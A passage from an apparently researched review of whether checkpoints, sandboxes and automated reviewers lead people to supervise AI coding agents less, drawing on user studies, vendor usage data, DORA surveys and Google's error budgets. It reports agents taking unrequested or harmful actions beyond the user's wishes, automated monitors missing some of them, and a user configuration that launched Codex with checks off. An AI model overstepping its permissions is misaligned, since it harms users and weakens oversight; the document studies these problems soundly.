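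### Reviewing with a safeguard in place

The testers all worked with the same permission system, whereas Yan (2026) compared three in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 Americans who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions over one day of emails, travel and banking. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were actions beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

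One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model approved eight actions and sent the other ten to the user for approval, including all seven that the user had not requested. A third group began by setting rules on whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

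The people who wrote rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that decided everything case by case. They felt just as much in control. Writing the rules may have made them feel safe and so less careful.

Yan warns against treating that gap in approvals as an effect of the rules, because the third group saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask". If someone had chosen "never", the system blocked the action and did not count it. This can't fully explain the gap, because when all seven actions are counted for everyone, about 60 percent went ahead in the third group and 40 percent in the first. The result was similar among the 94 people who joined while assignment was still fully random, although only 16 of them wrote rules.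 So this permission system does seem to have allowed more actions. We don't know whether a feeling of safety was the reason, since the groups also differed in how many prompts they saw and when they made their decisions.

The first two groups make a cleaner comparison, because everyone in both had to decide on all seven unrequested actions. People with a model screening requests approved 46.1 percent of these actions, and people without one approved 40.3 percent. A difference of six points could easily be chance with groups of 44 and 34. If the automated check made people careless about the requests that still reached them, the effect was probably not huge.

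Yan's results also bear on the question that the email task left open. In the first group, 35 percent of people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, the same share as let it buy $12 of travel insurance. Only 21 percent let it post publicly that the user was travelling, which was the least popular of the seven actions in all three groups. What people expect to lose probably matters more than either who sees an action or whether they can reverse it, taken alone. Few people would miss an old timesheet, and 88 percent allowed a phone call to the airport, even though that also involves an outsider.

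The first group refused about 60 percent of the unrequested actions, while the professional testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The first group's requests were in plain language and concerned familiar things like money and messages. Problems were also more common, occurring in seven of 18 prompts, while each tester faced one dangerous command in a whole session. A developer whose agent rarely does anything dangerous is in much the same position as the testers.

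### No direct test of undo

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to use an agent with or without checkpoints, undo or a sandbox, and then measured how much they delegate or how carefully they review. Experiments on approval tend to vary something else. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for example, 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions using one of four interfaces, which differed in what information they showed and how they organised it.

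*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. In it, 37 people, mostly students and researchers, supervised an agent working across several applications. Each person used two interfaces, with the order balanced across the group. One was an ordinary chat window beside a view of the agent's screen. The other was a control panel with checkpoints and rollback. It also showed what the agent had changed and marked each action as reversible, irreversible, or one that could only be made up for, such as by sending a cancellation notice after a mistaken message. Both interfaces replayed the same recorded behaviour, including mistakes, so the agent was no better in one than in the other.

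In Hedlund's terms, people had clearly noticed the protection. They trusted the agent more when they had the control panel, rating it 5.54 out of 7 compared with 4.36 without it, and felt more able to recover from mistakes. Eleven people rolled something back, 17 times in total, and 13 of those rollbacks were outside the two tasks that called for one.

Participants showed no sign of taking less care with the control panel. They answered 85 percent of questions about the state of the task correctly with it and 73 percent with the chat window, though only eight people answered such questions with both. They were about equally confident either way, so their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the control panel. They took longer to step in when something went wrong, a median of 85 seconds with the control panel compared with 66 with the chat window, but the difference was not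 statistically reliable.

This is mildly encouraging, but rollback was only one part of the control panel, which also showed the agent's changes clearly and so made it easier to pay attention. If rollback made people relax and the clearer display made them more alert, the two effects could have cancelled out. The labels may also have helped, because users who can see that an action is irreversible are less likely to assume that rollback can undo everything. Ordinary checkpoints in coding agents don't label every action this way.

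The study also doesn't show whether people would have delegated more, because the recorded runs fixed what the agent did and participants couldn't give it extra tasks or turn off approvals. Higher trust is a poor substitute for measuring delegation. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people chose between rejecting an AI system's help, verifying it, and delegating fully. Across 392 trials, people who trusted the system more tended to delegate more, but in 79.3 percent of high-trust trials, they still kept control by verifying or rejecting its help.

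Pochampally and colleagues call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to others separately while keeping the stakes the same. Until someone runs one, the best evidence that easy recovery from mistakes changes behaviour at a computer comes from the puzzle experiments of the 1990s, in which people planned less when recovery was easy.

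## Usage records from deployed coding agents

Unlike the testers who approved dangerous commands while working on other people's code, the developers in usage records are doing their own work and have something to lose from a mistake. Companies that sell coding agents collect these records across millions of sessions, and a few have published totals. But the companies choose what to publish, and when they change a safety feature, they usually change something else at the same time.

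### What makers expect the features to do

Makers of coding agents openly hope that these features will lead people to delegate more. When Anthropic released checkpoints in September 2025, it presented them as a way to hand over tasks "with confidence while maintaining control", and suggested combining them with subagents (helper agents that work in parallel) and background tasks. Amazon's announcement of checkpoints in its coding tool Kiro, *Never lose your way*, compares them to auto-save points in a video game and invites developers to let the agent attempt ambitious reorganisations of their code. Salesforce advises programmers to use auto-approve "more confidently" because they can always roll back.

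The maker of Cline, another coding agent, gives the most explicit advice. Cline's *Checkpoints* tells users to let the agent move fast instead of carefully reviewing every change, because the loss from a mistake "drops to nearly zero". It recommends turning on auto-approve for file edits and commands, reviewing the work once at the end, and restoring a checkpoint if something is wrong. In the theory section's notation, Cline's maker is claiming that c′, the loss from a repairable mishap, is close to zero. The advice leaves out qD, the loss from mishaps that restoring files can't repair, even though it covers commands, which can cause such mishaps.

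Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, says that a tight perimeter means "you can relax oversight". The company supplies a ready-made container so that Claude Code can run unattended. It also now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

Anthropic's explanation for this is close to Peltzman's. It says that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do has grown along with the agent's access. But it also says that agents can now do much more valuable work, so refusing them access means giving up more than before. Safety features are therefore only part of its explanation.

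For months, Amazon's Kiro team refused to add a button that would run every task in a plan without a pause, even though users kept asking for one. Ding and Swaminathan explain in *Run all tasks* that in internal tests the agent sometimes worked well alone, but at other times users spent too long backtracking to find where things had gone wrong. The team added the button only after building automatic tests that check each task's output against the requirements. Rewinding is less useful when a developer doesn't know which of 20 tasks introduced the fault, so better checking can be a stronger reason to give an agent autonomy than easier recovery.

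All of this is evidence of what makers want users to do. A user who turns on auto-approve after getting checkpoints may therefore just be following the makers' instructions.

### Fewer prompts by design

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. The agent has more autonomy because it takes more steps without approval, but developers may not have changed their behavior at all. The sandbox lets commands run without asking as long as they stay within its limits, so there would be fewer prompts even if developers were exactly as careful as before. To find risk compensation, we would need to know how closely developers read the remaining prompts and how many extra jobs they give the agent, neither of which Anthropic reports.

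Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a mode of Codex in which a second agent judges any action that would leave the sandbox. In this mode, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would interrupt the user. The reviewing agent approves 713 of them and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stops to ask the user after the other three. Interruptions therefore fall from 720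 to three without any change in the user.

Users choose whether to turn these features on. On the platforms where Cursor offers its sandbox, about a third of requests now use it. At the end of April 2026, about a week after OpenAI made Auto-review public, the mode accounted for most of OpenAI staff's use of the Codex desktop app. OpenAI measured use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so long tasks count for more.

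Quick adoption of Auto-review could still mean less risk-taking, depending on what people used before. Developers who switch from manual approval give the agent more autonomy, while those who switch from Full Access, which has no sandbox and no approvals, give it less. Trębacz and colleagues built Auto-review partly to attract Full Access users, but they don't report how many users came from each mode.

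### Autonomy and experience

A setting that users choose is a better test of behaviour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 percent of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic released checkpoints later that month, so almost everyone in the data had checkpoints for almost the whole time. Getting checkpoints therefore can't explain why experienced users differ from new ones, but learning to rely on them could. A developer who has rewound successfully 30 times may feel safer than she did in her first week, though her actual protection is the same. The data can't distinguish this explanation from several others.

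Claude Code asked for approval by default, so most people began by giving it little autonomy, whatever they preferred. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in autonomy may come from users adjusting the product to suit them as they learn what it can do.

Another explanation is that different people make up each end of the curve. Anthropic published the study five months after the first of these users signed up, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 become heavy users but only 28 of the 80 do, the auto-approve rate among heavy users is 20 out of 48, or 42 percent. The rate has roughly doubled from 20 percent, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Following the same people over time would avoid this problem, just as the seat-belt research avoided it by comparing each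 state with itself.

The agents and the work were changing too. By the time anyone reached 750 sessions, Anthropic had released better models, which gave people a good reason to supervise less. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent. A file checkpoint often can't reverse the effects of this work, so users may have become more exposed to mishaps that checkpoints don't cover, even if their habits stayed the same.

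In that study, Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users it rated as experts in the subject of the task and about five for novices, a ratio of 2.4. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9 percent more actions, which gives a ratio of only about 1.4 between experts and novices. Expertise in a subject isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but a similar adjustment might also shrink the gap in auto-approve.

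A second measure of autonomy is the length of a turn, which is the time Claude Code works between a user's instruction and its next stop. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so we can't infer much about ordinary use from this growth. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole cause. A one-off release of checkpoints doesn't explain smooth growth very well either, unless people came to rely on them gradually. The data start in late September, so there is no earlier period for comparison.

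Anthropic's figures for its own staff cover the months before and after the release. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, and people have less reason to step in when the agent fails less often.

### Whether experienced users still pay attention

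More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when needed. If that is right, people give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience without necessarily becoming less careful.

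The change in interruptions is hard to interpret, though. A user who approves every step can correct the agent at an approval prompt. Once she turns off these prompts, she has to interrupt the agent to correct it, so the interruption rate can rise even if she makes fewer corrections overall. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more guidance.

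Many interruptions aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something in 32 percent. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had received enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users have similar reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about three turns out of every 100, but we don't know how many of the other 97 they watched.

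In its May 2026 post on containment, Anthropic is more cautious about this style of supervision. It warns that the user must be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off track, and that noticing becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in teams.

Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones, probably because approving every step takes longer when there are more steps. About 80 percent of actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Anthropic doesn't report whether people supervised those agents less than the unprotected ones, which would have been a more direct test of risk compensation.

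About 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of roughly ten actions each, so at the same rate there would be about one irreversible action every three sessions. Users presumably wanted most of these actions, but an undo button could not reverse the ones they didn't want.

### People who drop the checks anyway

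Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93 percent reported earlier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The refusal rate therefore fell by more than half, from 7 to 3 percent, but it isn't clear that people became less careful. Agents may have made fewer bad requests, and the mix of users and prompts may have changed.

A high approval rate is also weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it reviews in real use, yet it rejected 90 percent of the test cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. Approval rates therefore can't be used to distinguish careful users from careless ones. The evidence that people rarely catch a dangerous command comes instead from the experiment with 1,053 testers.

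Users pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Anthropic reports that they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to understand than a shell command, and rejecting it may only mean asking for a change. Still, a rate this high means users haven't stopped thinking about what the agent does. Salerno and colleagues point out that no earlier research had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests, so there is little evidence to explain the difference.

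Many users avoid approval prompts. In mid-2026, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. About 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about a shell command. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow the programs that run Python or similar languages. These permissions are almost equivalent in practice, because an agent can put any code in a Python script.

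These figures are evidence against risk compensation as the main reason people give agents more autonomy. Many people have stopped reviewing shell commands, which checkpoints don't cover. If people relaxed because of checkpoints, we would expect them to relax most about file edits, which a checkpoint can undo. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic gives no matching figure for people who auto-approve only file edits.

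Accounts from the companies that make these agents suggest that people mostly want to save effort. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring, whereas bypass mode needs no upkeep but offers no protection. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users switch to Full Access or write rules that allow far too much. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", and one employee had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with all its checks turned off.

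In some cases, loose supervision came first and the sandbox was a response to it. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company built its sandbox after seeing users give agents overly broad permissions. Zed, which makes another code editor, likewise presents its default sandbox as an alternative to both tedious approvals and agents that run unchecked. Someone who compared sandboxes and supervision across companies could easily mistake the effect for the cause, as people did with the Bordeaux helmet study.

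However, some people who bypass the prompts still have other protection. Claude Code makes checkpoints automatically, and many projects are under version control. Some developers also use bypass mode inside a container that limits the damage, and Anthropic built its ready-made container for this kind of unattended work. For them, turning off the prompts could be a clear and sensible case of risk compensation. Anthropic doesn't separate these sessions from those on an unprotected laptop. If most of the 25 percent ran in containers, the bypass figure would support risk compensation instead of counting against it. The broad permission rules would still be hard to explain this way, at least for people who use them outside a sandbox.

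### Harm in flagged sessions

Only one published set of usage figures bears directly on whether total harm rises. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, each on a ten-point scale. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

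Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

Taken at face value, this means users could give the agent more autonomy and suffer less harm, because the automated check more than made up for the lost approvals. If harm grows in proportion to the amount of work, total harm would return to its old level only if users did 2.6 times as much work. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). An increase of that size would raise harm from 2.4 to 3.0, and the offset would be (3.0 − 2.4) / (6.3 − 2.4), or about 0.15.

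But there are good reasons to be cautious about this comparison. One is that it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the safety system flagged 100 of the manual sessions, about six of those would contain serious unintended harm. If it flagged 300 of the auto mode sessions, perhaps because they run longer and give it more to flag, about seven would. Auto mode would then have a lower rate of harm among flagged sessions but slightly more harm overall. Anthropic hasn't published the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so we can't rule this out.

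Users also choose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves will do their most dangerous work under manual approval. Some of the extra harm in manual sessions could therefore come from the work rather than the mode. The sample includes only accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data. Nobody asked the users what they had lost, so a model did the grading.

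The comparison also leaves out people who review carefully. According to Anthropic's earlier post on auto mode, the system missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, and the company conceded that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action. The comparison doesn't include bypass mode either, so it can't show how much harm people cause when they drop human review without replacing it.

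These figures come from the same report as the tester experiment, and Anthropic had the same interest in the result. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, asked for more independent confirmation of the report's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The flagged sessions need outside checking at least as much.

### Other records, and the missing before-and-after study

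Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which doesn't rely on data from the agents' makers, examined 230 pull requests written by agents and merged into established public projects on GitHub in May and early June 2026. GitHub recorded no human reviewer for 44.3 percent of them. Version control makes a merge fairly easy to reverse, so this fits the idea that people take less care when they can undo a change. But the figures don't include pull requests written by people in the same projects, which may also go unreviewed, and a developer can read a change without leaving a formal review. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33 percent for Claude Code to 88 percent for Cursor. Both tools have checkpoints, so the difference probably reflects who uses each one and for what.

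The best usage evidence would compare the same people before and after they received a checkpoint or sandbox, but we found no published study that does this. Claude Code's checkpoint release would be a poor subject for such a study because Anthropic introduced a new default model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and promoted subagents and background tasks in the same announcement. If users delegated more afterward, any of these could be the reason.

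Cursor released its sandbox in stages, which gives researchers a better opportunity to measure its effect. Individual subscribers on Apple computers got it first, team and enterprise customers got it later, and the company extended it to Linux and Windows over the following months. Researchers could use these dates much as Cohen and Einav used the dates of seat-belt laws, comparing people who had just received the sandbox with similar people who hadn't. They would need to measure new tasks, broader permissions and time spent reviewing, and exclude the approval prompts that the sandbox removes by itself. Cursor must have much of this data, but it has published only the 40 percent reduction in stops and the share of requests that use the sandbox.

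Later records will be harder to interpret because companies keep changing the defaults. Claude Code's auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor has also made its automated reviewer the default for new users, and that only about 7 percent of chats in that mode now interrupt the user. A setting the user chose may also change without the user intending it. In *Run mode not respected*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, a user complained that a pre-ticked box on a single approval prompt had changed the setting for all future work. Cursor acknowledged that this wasn't clear enough about consent. A usage log would record the change as a user granting more autonomy.

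Outside researchers can study public collections of coding sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026, which spans the release of Claude Code's checkpoints. More than a quarter of the sessions come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection by Baumann and colleagues that starts in January 2026, after the release. The rest come from developers who left their chat histories in public projects. People who work in public may be more careful than most, and those who handle databases of customer records are less likely to publish their sessions.

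## Records of software teams that can roll back

Professional software teams could undo their mistakes long before AI agents existed, and many deliberately take more risk because of this. They also count their failures, which few individual developers do. Their experience is the strongest evidence that taking more risk can be sensible when mistakes are reversible.

### Why teams stopped trying to avoid every failure

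Until the early 2010s, many companies treated software releases as dangerous, according to Gene Kim, whose early surveys grew into Google's DORA research programme. In his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), he writes that a release could involve hundreds of error-prone manual steps and, despite all the planning, caused so much disruption that companies released only once a year.

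Releasing only once a year was partly self-defeating as a precaution, because each release bundled hundreds of changes. When something broke, engineers had to work out which change was responsible, and going back to the old version also threw away all the good changes. A team that releases one change at a time knows what to undo and loses little by undoing it. Kim's 2013 survey suggested that several releases a day was not a crazy idea, and that reliability seemed to require smaller, far more frequent releases. By 2015, Amazon was making 136,000 a day.

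Teams added other ways to limit the damage. In a staged rollout, they give the new version to a small share of users first and extend it to everyone only if nothing breaks. Many also use automatic rollback, in which monitoring software restores the old version when errors rise, without waiting for an engineer.

Suppose a team releases 40 changes together once a month. Half of these releases fail, and each failure takes six hours to fix, so users lose three hours a month on average. The team then starts releasing each change separately, with automatic rollback, and spends less time checking each one beforehand. Now 5 percent of releases fail, but each failure lasts only ten minutes. Failures rise from one every two months to two a month, yet users lose only 20 minutes a month. Anyone who counted only failures would conclude that automatic rollback had made things worse.

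### Google's error budget

Some teams decide in advance how much failure they will accept. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large services, explains how the company does this with an error budget. Product managers set a reliability target, and the budget is the amount of failure that target allows. A service with a target of 99.9 percent can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, or about 130 minutes in a quarter, the period Google usually uses for its budgets.

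Google mostly counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99 percent can fail 250 of them. Under this method, a staged rollout reduces how much of the error budget a faulty version uses. If the version reaches only 5 percent of users and fails completely for 20 minutes, it counts the same as one minute of total downtime. TechBeacon recommends gradual releases because the team can roll back before a fault uses up the error budget.

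The team may release new versions while some budget remains. If the budget runs out, the team pauses releases and works on testing and resilience instead. Google also describes gentler policies, in which a team slows its releases or rolls some back as the budget runs low.

The budget gives teams a reason to take more risk when protection improves. Suppose one release in 20 fails and each failure causes 20 minutes of downtime. A monthly budget of 43 minutes covers two failures, or about 40 releases. If automatic rollback cuts each failure to four minutes, the same budget covers ten failures, or about 200 releases. A team that uses the whole budget in both cases causes users the same amount of downtime. The offset is 1, as Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts, but here the team has chosen it.

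Google would not regard this as a wasted safety gain, because it treats a reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum. Extra reliability costs money and slows down new features, and someone whose phone works 99 percent of the time can't tell whether the service behind it works 99.99 or 99.999 percent of the time. In one of Google's examples, a service earns $1 million, and raising its target from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would bring in another $900, so the improvement isn't worth making if it costs more than that. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* says that 100 percent is the wrong target for almost everything, but makes an exception for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, where a failure can kill someone before anyone can roll it back.

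### How a budget differs from becoming careless

A team with an error budget writes down how much failure it will accept, whereas the Munich taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes never decided how many crashes they would accept. A monitoring system that neither the developers nor the reliability engineers control measures how much of the budget the team has used. Outages that aren't the developers' fault count too, so if a network failure takes the service down, the team has to release less for the rest of the quarter.

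The stop also changes incentives before it takes effect. Google reports that developers themselves ask for more testing when the budget is nearly gone, because running out would delay their launch. The model of optimal autonomy in the theory section depends on each user weighing these costs correctly, but here everyone can see them on a chart.

This only works if somebody has the authority to halt a launch, as Google acknowledges. It also lets a team that is struggling to release new features loosen its target. That could make the halt meaningless, although the team has to make the change openly.

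A company that sets its own target may also be choosing how much downtime other people will suffer. Google describes a 99.9 percent availability target for its paid office software, along with a stricter internal target and a contract that penalizes Google if it misses the public one. The penalties shift some of the customers' losses to Google, which reduces the moral hazard, but users of a free service have no such contract.

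A budget based on downtime can also miss the worst failures. Google compares two faults in a contacts app. One sometimes stops profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both might produce the same number of errors, but the second could destroy users' trust, and Google thinks it would be right to take the whole service down while engineers fix it. Rolling back the software would prevent further leaks but couldn't undo those that had already happened.

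### How often teams release, fail and recover

Google's account describes how a well-run company wants its teams to work. DORA's surveys cover a much wider range of teams. In June and July 2025, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Its researchers also interviewed 78 people.

About 23 percent of respondents said their organisation releases software at least once a day, while 24 percent said it releases less than once a month. About 62 percent said that at most 16 percent of their changes cause a problem that needs fixing, but 18 percent said more than 32 percent do.

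Teams often recover more slowly than the case for rollback assumes. Only 21 percent of teams usually restore service within an hour, and about 44 percent need a day or longer. A complete outage lasting one day would use up 33 months of the downtime allowed by a 99.9 percent target. Many of these problems were probably partial, but teams that recover this slowly can't justify frequent failures the way Google does.

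Teams that release quickly don't necessarily fail more. DORA sorted respondents into seven groups, and the two best, which together made up 40 percent of the sample, combined fast delivery with few failures. DORA's conclusion that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth goes too far, because the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the same team sped up. Skilled teams with good tools may do better at both.

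DORA itself brings up risk compensation when it discusses internal platforms, the shared tools that a company's developers use to test, release and run software. Respondents with better platforms reported better products and higher productivity, but also slightly more instability. DORA measures instability by the share of releases that fail and the share that teams make only to fix an earlier problem. It suggests that quick, easy recovery encourages teams to experiment more and accept more minor failures. One interviewee described releasing changes as soon as they were ready, because a failed release rarely took the site down.

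This explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. Companies may build platforms because their systems are already complicated and prone to failure. DORA's explanation also doesn't fit well with its results from the previous year. In 2024, it linked platforms to more instability and slower delivery, but we would expect faster delivery if teams were giving up some stability for speed.

### AI, instability and rollback

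DORA found in 2024 that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2 percent more instability and 1.5 percent less throughput, its measure of how quickly changes reach users. In 2025, people who used AI more reported higher throughput but still more instability.

Instability is a rate, like the mishap rates in the theory section, so finding the total number of failures means multiplying it by the number of releases. If a team goes from 100 releases with a 5 percent failure rate to 120 releases with a 6 percent rate, its failures rise from 5 to 7.2, or 44 percent. To keep total downtime the same, it would have to cut its average recovery time by about 30 percent.

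DORA found no evidence that the usual harms of instability were weaker among people who used AI more. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. This is a reason for caution about the argument that extra failures matter less with AI because teams can fix them quickly. The same test on teams that recover fast, with or without AI, would provide more direct evidence about rollback.

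In the same survey, AI use was more strongly linked to how effective people felt among those who committed their work often, and to team performance among those who often used rollback. DORA calls version control a "psychological safety net" that lets teams experiment with confidence, but it didn't find that relying on rollback directly reduces instability. It suspects that AI produces larger batches of code, which are harder to review, and that rollback helps teams cope with the resulting failures.

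That would fit risk compensation, but it would also fit AI raising the failure rate first and teams then rolling back more because they have more to undo. DORA asks how often people use rollback, which doesn't show whether they have a good rollback system or just need one often. A team with an excellent rollback system and very few failures would hardly ever use it.

Extra risk can also come before the work on protection, as it did with Cursor's sandbox. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify reviewed its quality controls, including its ability to roll back changes, after AI had more than doubled the number of changes the company merged each month.

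### What the surveys cannot show

DORA says its results are comparisons between people rather than measured effects. It adjusts for differences it considers important, such as a person's role and resources, but can't rule out the influence of others. For example, companies under pressure to deliver may both adopt AI and skip their tests. The survey answers were all collected at one time, so they can't show whether a team's failures rose after it gained a safety feature.

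DORA's score for AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how often they use it, and how much they trust its output. People who trust AI more may check it less, so some of the link between adoption and instability could come from less checking rather than more use. The survey also compares one person's AI use with the failure rate of software that a whole team maintains, and it relies on respondents' estimates of that rate. DORA recruited many respondents through blog posts, email and social media, which probably attracted people interested in the subject.

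Sixty-one percent of respondents never used AI in a mode where it works without direct oversight, which is the main limit on applying the 2025 results to AI agents. Most of those results therefore describe developers who used a chatbot or accepted suggested code, rather than long unattended runs like those in Claude Code's usage records.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) builds on the earlier research to help companies estimate their gains from AI. It predicts a temporary fall in productivity and a period of instability after adoption, which it calls a "tuition cost". According to InfoQ (2026), the report's sample budget calculation uses a hypothetical rise in the share of failed changes from 5 to 6 percent and estimates that the extra downtime would cost $344,000.

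Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that speed had improved before stability, and more recent data suggest that the instability might indeed be temporary. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million automated test runs from August 2026. Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells software that runs such tests. Success rates on the main branch, the shared version of a project's code, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. Most teams still weren't delivering any faster. These are tests of code, though, and a failed test often means a team caught a mistake before it could hurt anyone.

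### Where an individual's position differs

A developer working alone with an agent can copy some of these habits, such as committing after each small change, trying it on a staging copy, and going back to the last good version when something breaks. But an operations team usually owns the system it restores, while her agent may be sending email or changing a client's server. Monitoring also alerts the team to a failure within minutes. She may not learn that the agent broke something until a customer complains, and by then rolling back could destroy a week of later work.

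A service with 2.5 million requests a day produces enough errors for its engineers to spot a small change in the failure rate. The developer in the theory section has far fewer to count, with an out-of-scope mishap only about once in ten months. She could set a monthly budget for repairable mishaps, say three hours of lost work, and go back to approving every step once she had used it up. But if she set a monthly budget for the rare, serious mishaps, she would have used none of it in almost every month, however careless she had become.

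## Tests of what can be undone, and of controls built on the answer

An operations team usually knows what its rollback covers because the team built it and uses it often, whereas a developer with a coding agent has to learn what the agent's checkpoints cover from the product's documentation. In the theory section's example, the share of the loss that a checkpoint covered mattered much more than how well the checkpoint worked, so gaps in coverage are worth knowing in detail.

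### What a rewind leaves behind

Claude Code's checkpoints don't capture changes made by shell commands, and Anthropic lists several other gaps. A rewind usually doesn't restore edits by subagents, although Anthropic suggested combining checkpoints with subagents when it launched them. It also skips files that are links to files stored elsewhere. It normally leaves the user's own edits and those from other sessions in place, unless they affect files that the current session also edited. Claude Code deletes old snapshots, by default about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git.

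The shell gap is large. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that shell commands made up 60.4 percent of an agent's tool calls on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done mostly at the command line. Many of these commands probably changed nothing that a checkpoint would need to save, since that was true of more than three quarters of the agent's turns. But a developer can't easily tell which commands did, because a command that runs a script looks the same whether the script prints a line or rewrites a folder.

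The same researchers tested how much of an agent's working state must be restored for it to continue after an interruption. They interrupted 50 tasks that an agent could finish, each at a random point, and restored different parts of that state. When they restored only the conversation, a live model finished 28 percent of the tasks. Restoring all the files as well raised this only to 34 percent, because programs that had been running were still missing. Starting again from scratch worked every time but took about one and a half times as long. These results show that an environment can still be broken after all its files are restored. They don't mean that rewinds usually fail, because carrying on after a crash is a harder test than getting source files back.

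GitHub has tried two designs for the rewind feature in Copilot CLI, its command-line agent. The older one returned the whole workspace to a snapshot. This reversed the effects of shell commands on the workspace, but it also erased anything the user had written since the snapshot, and the rewind was irreversible. In August, GitHub (2026) announced a version that restores the files Copilot changed but preserves later edits by skipping any file that no longer matches what Copilot last wrote.

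The new version skips files over 10 MB. It also saves none of a turn's changes if the agent changes more than 500 files in that turn, so it can't help with the biggest mistakes. In September 2026, a GitHub help page described the new behaviour but still included the old warning that a rewind reverts everything, so even a developer who read it could have misunderstood what a rewind does.

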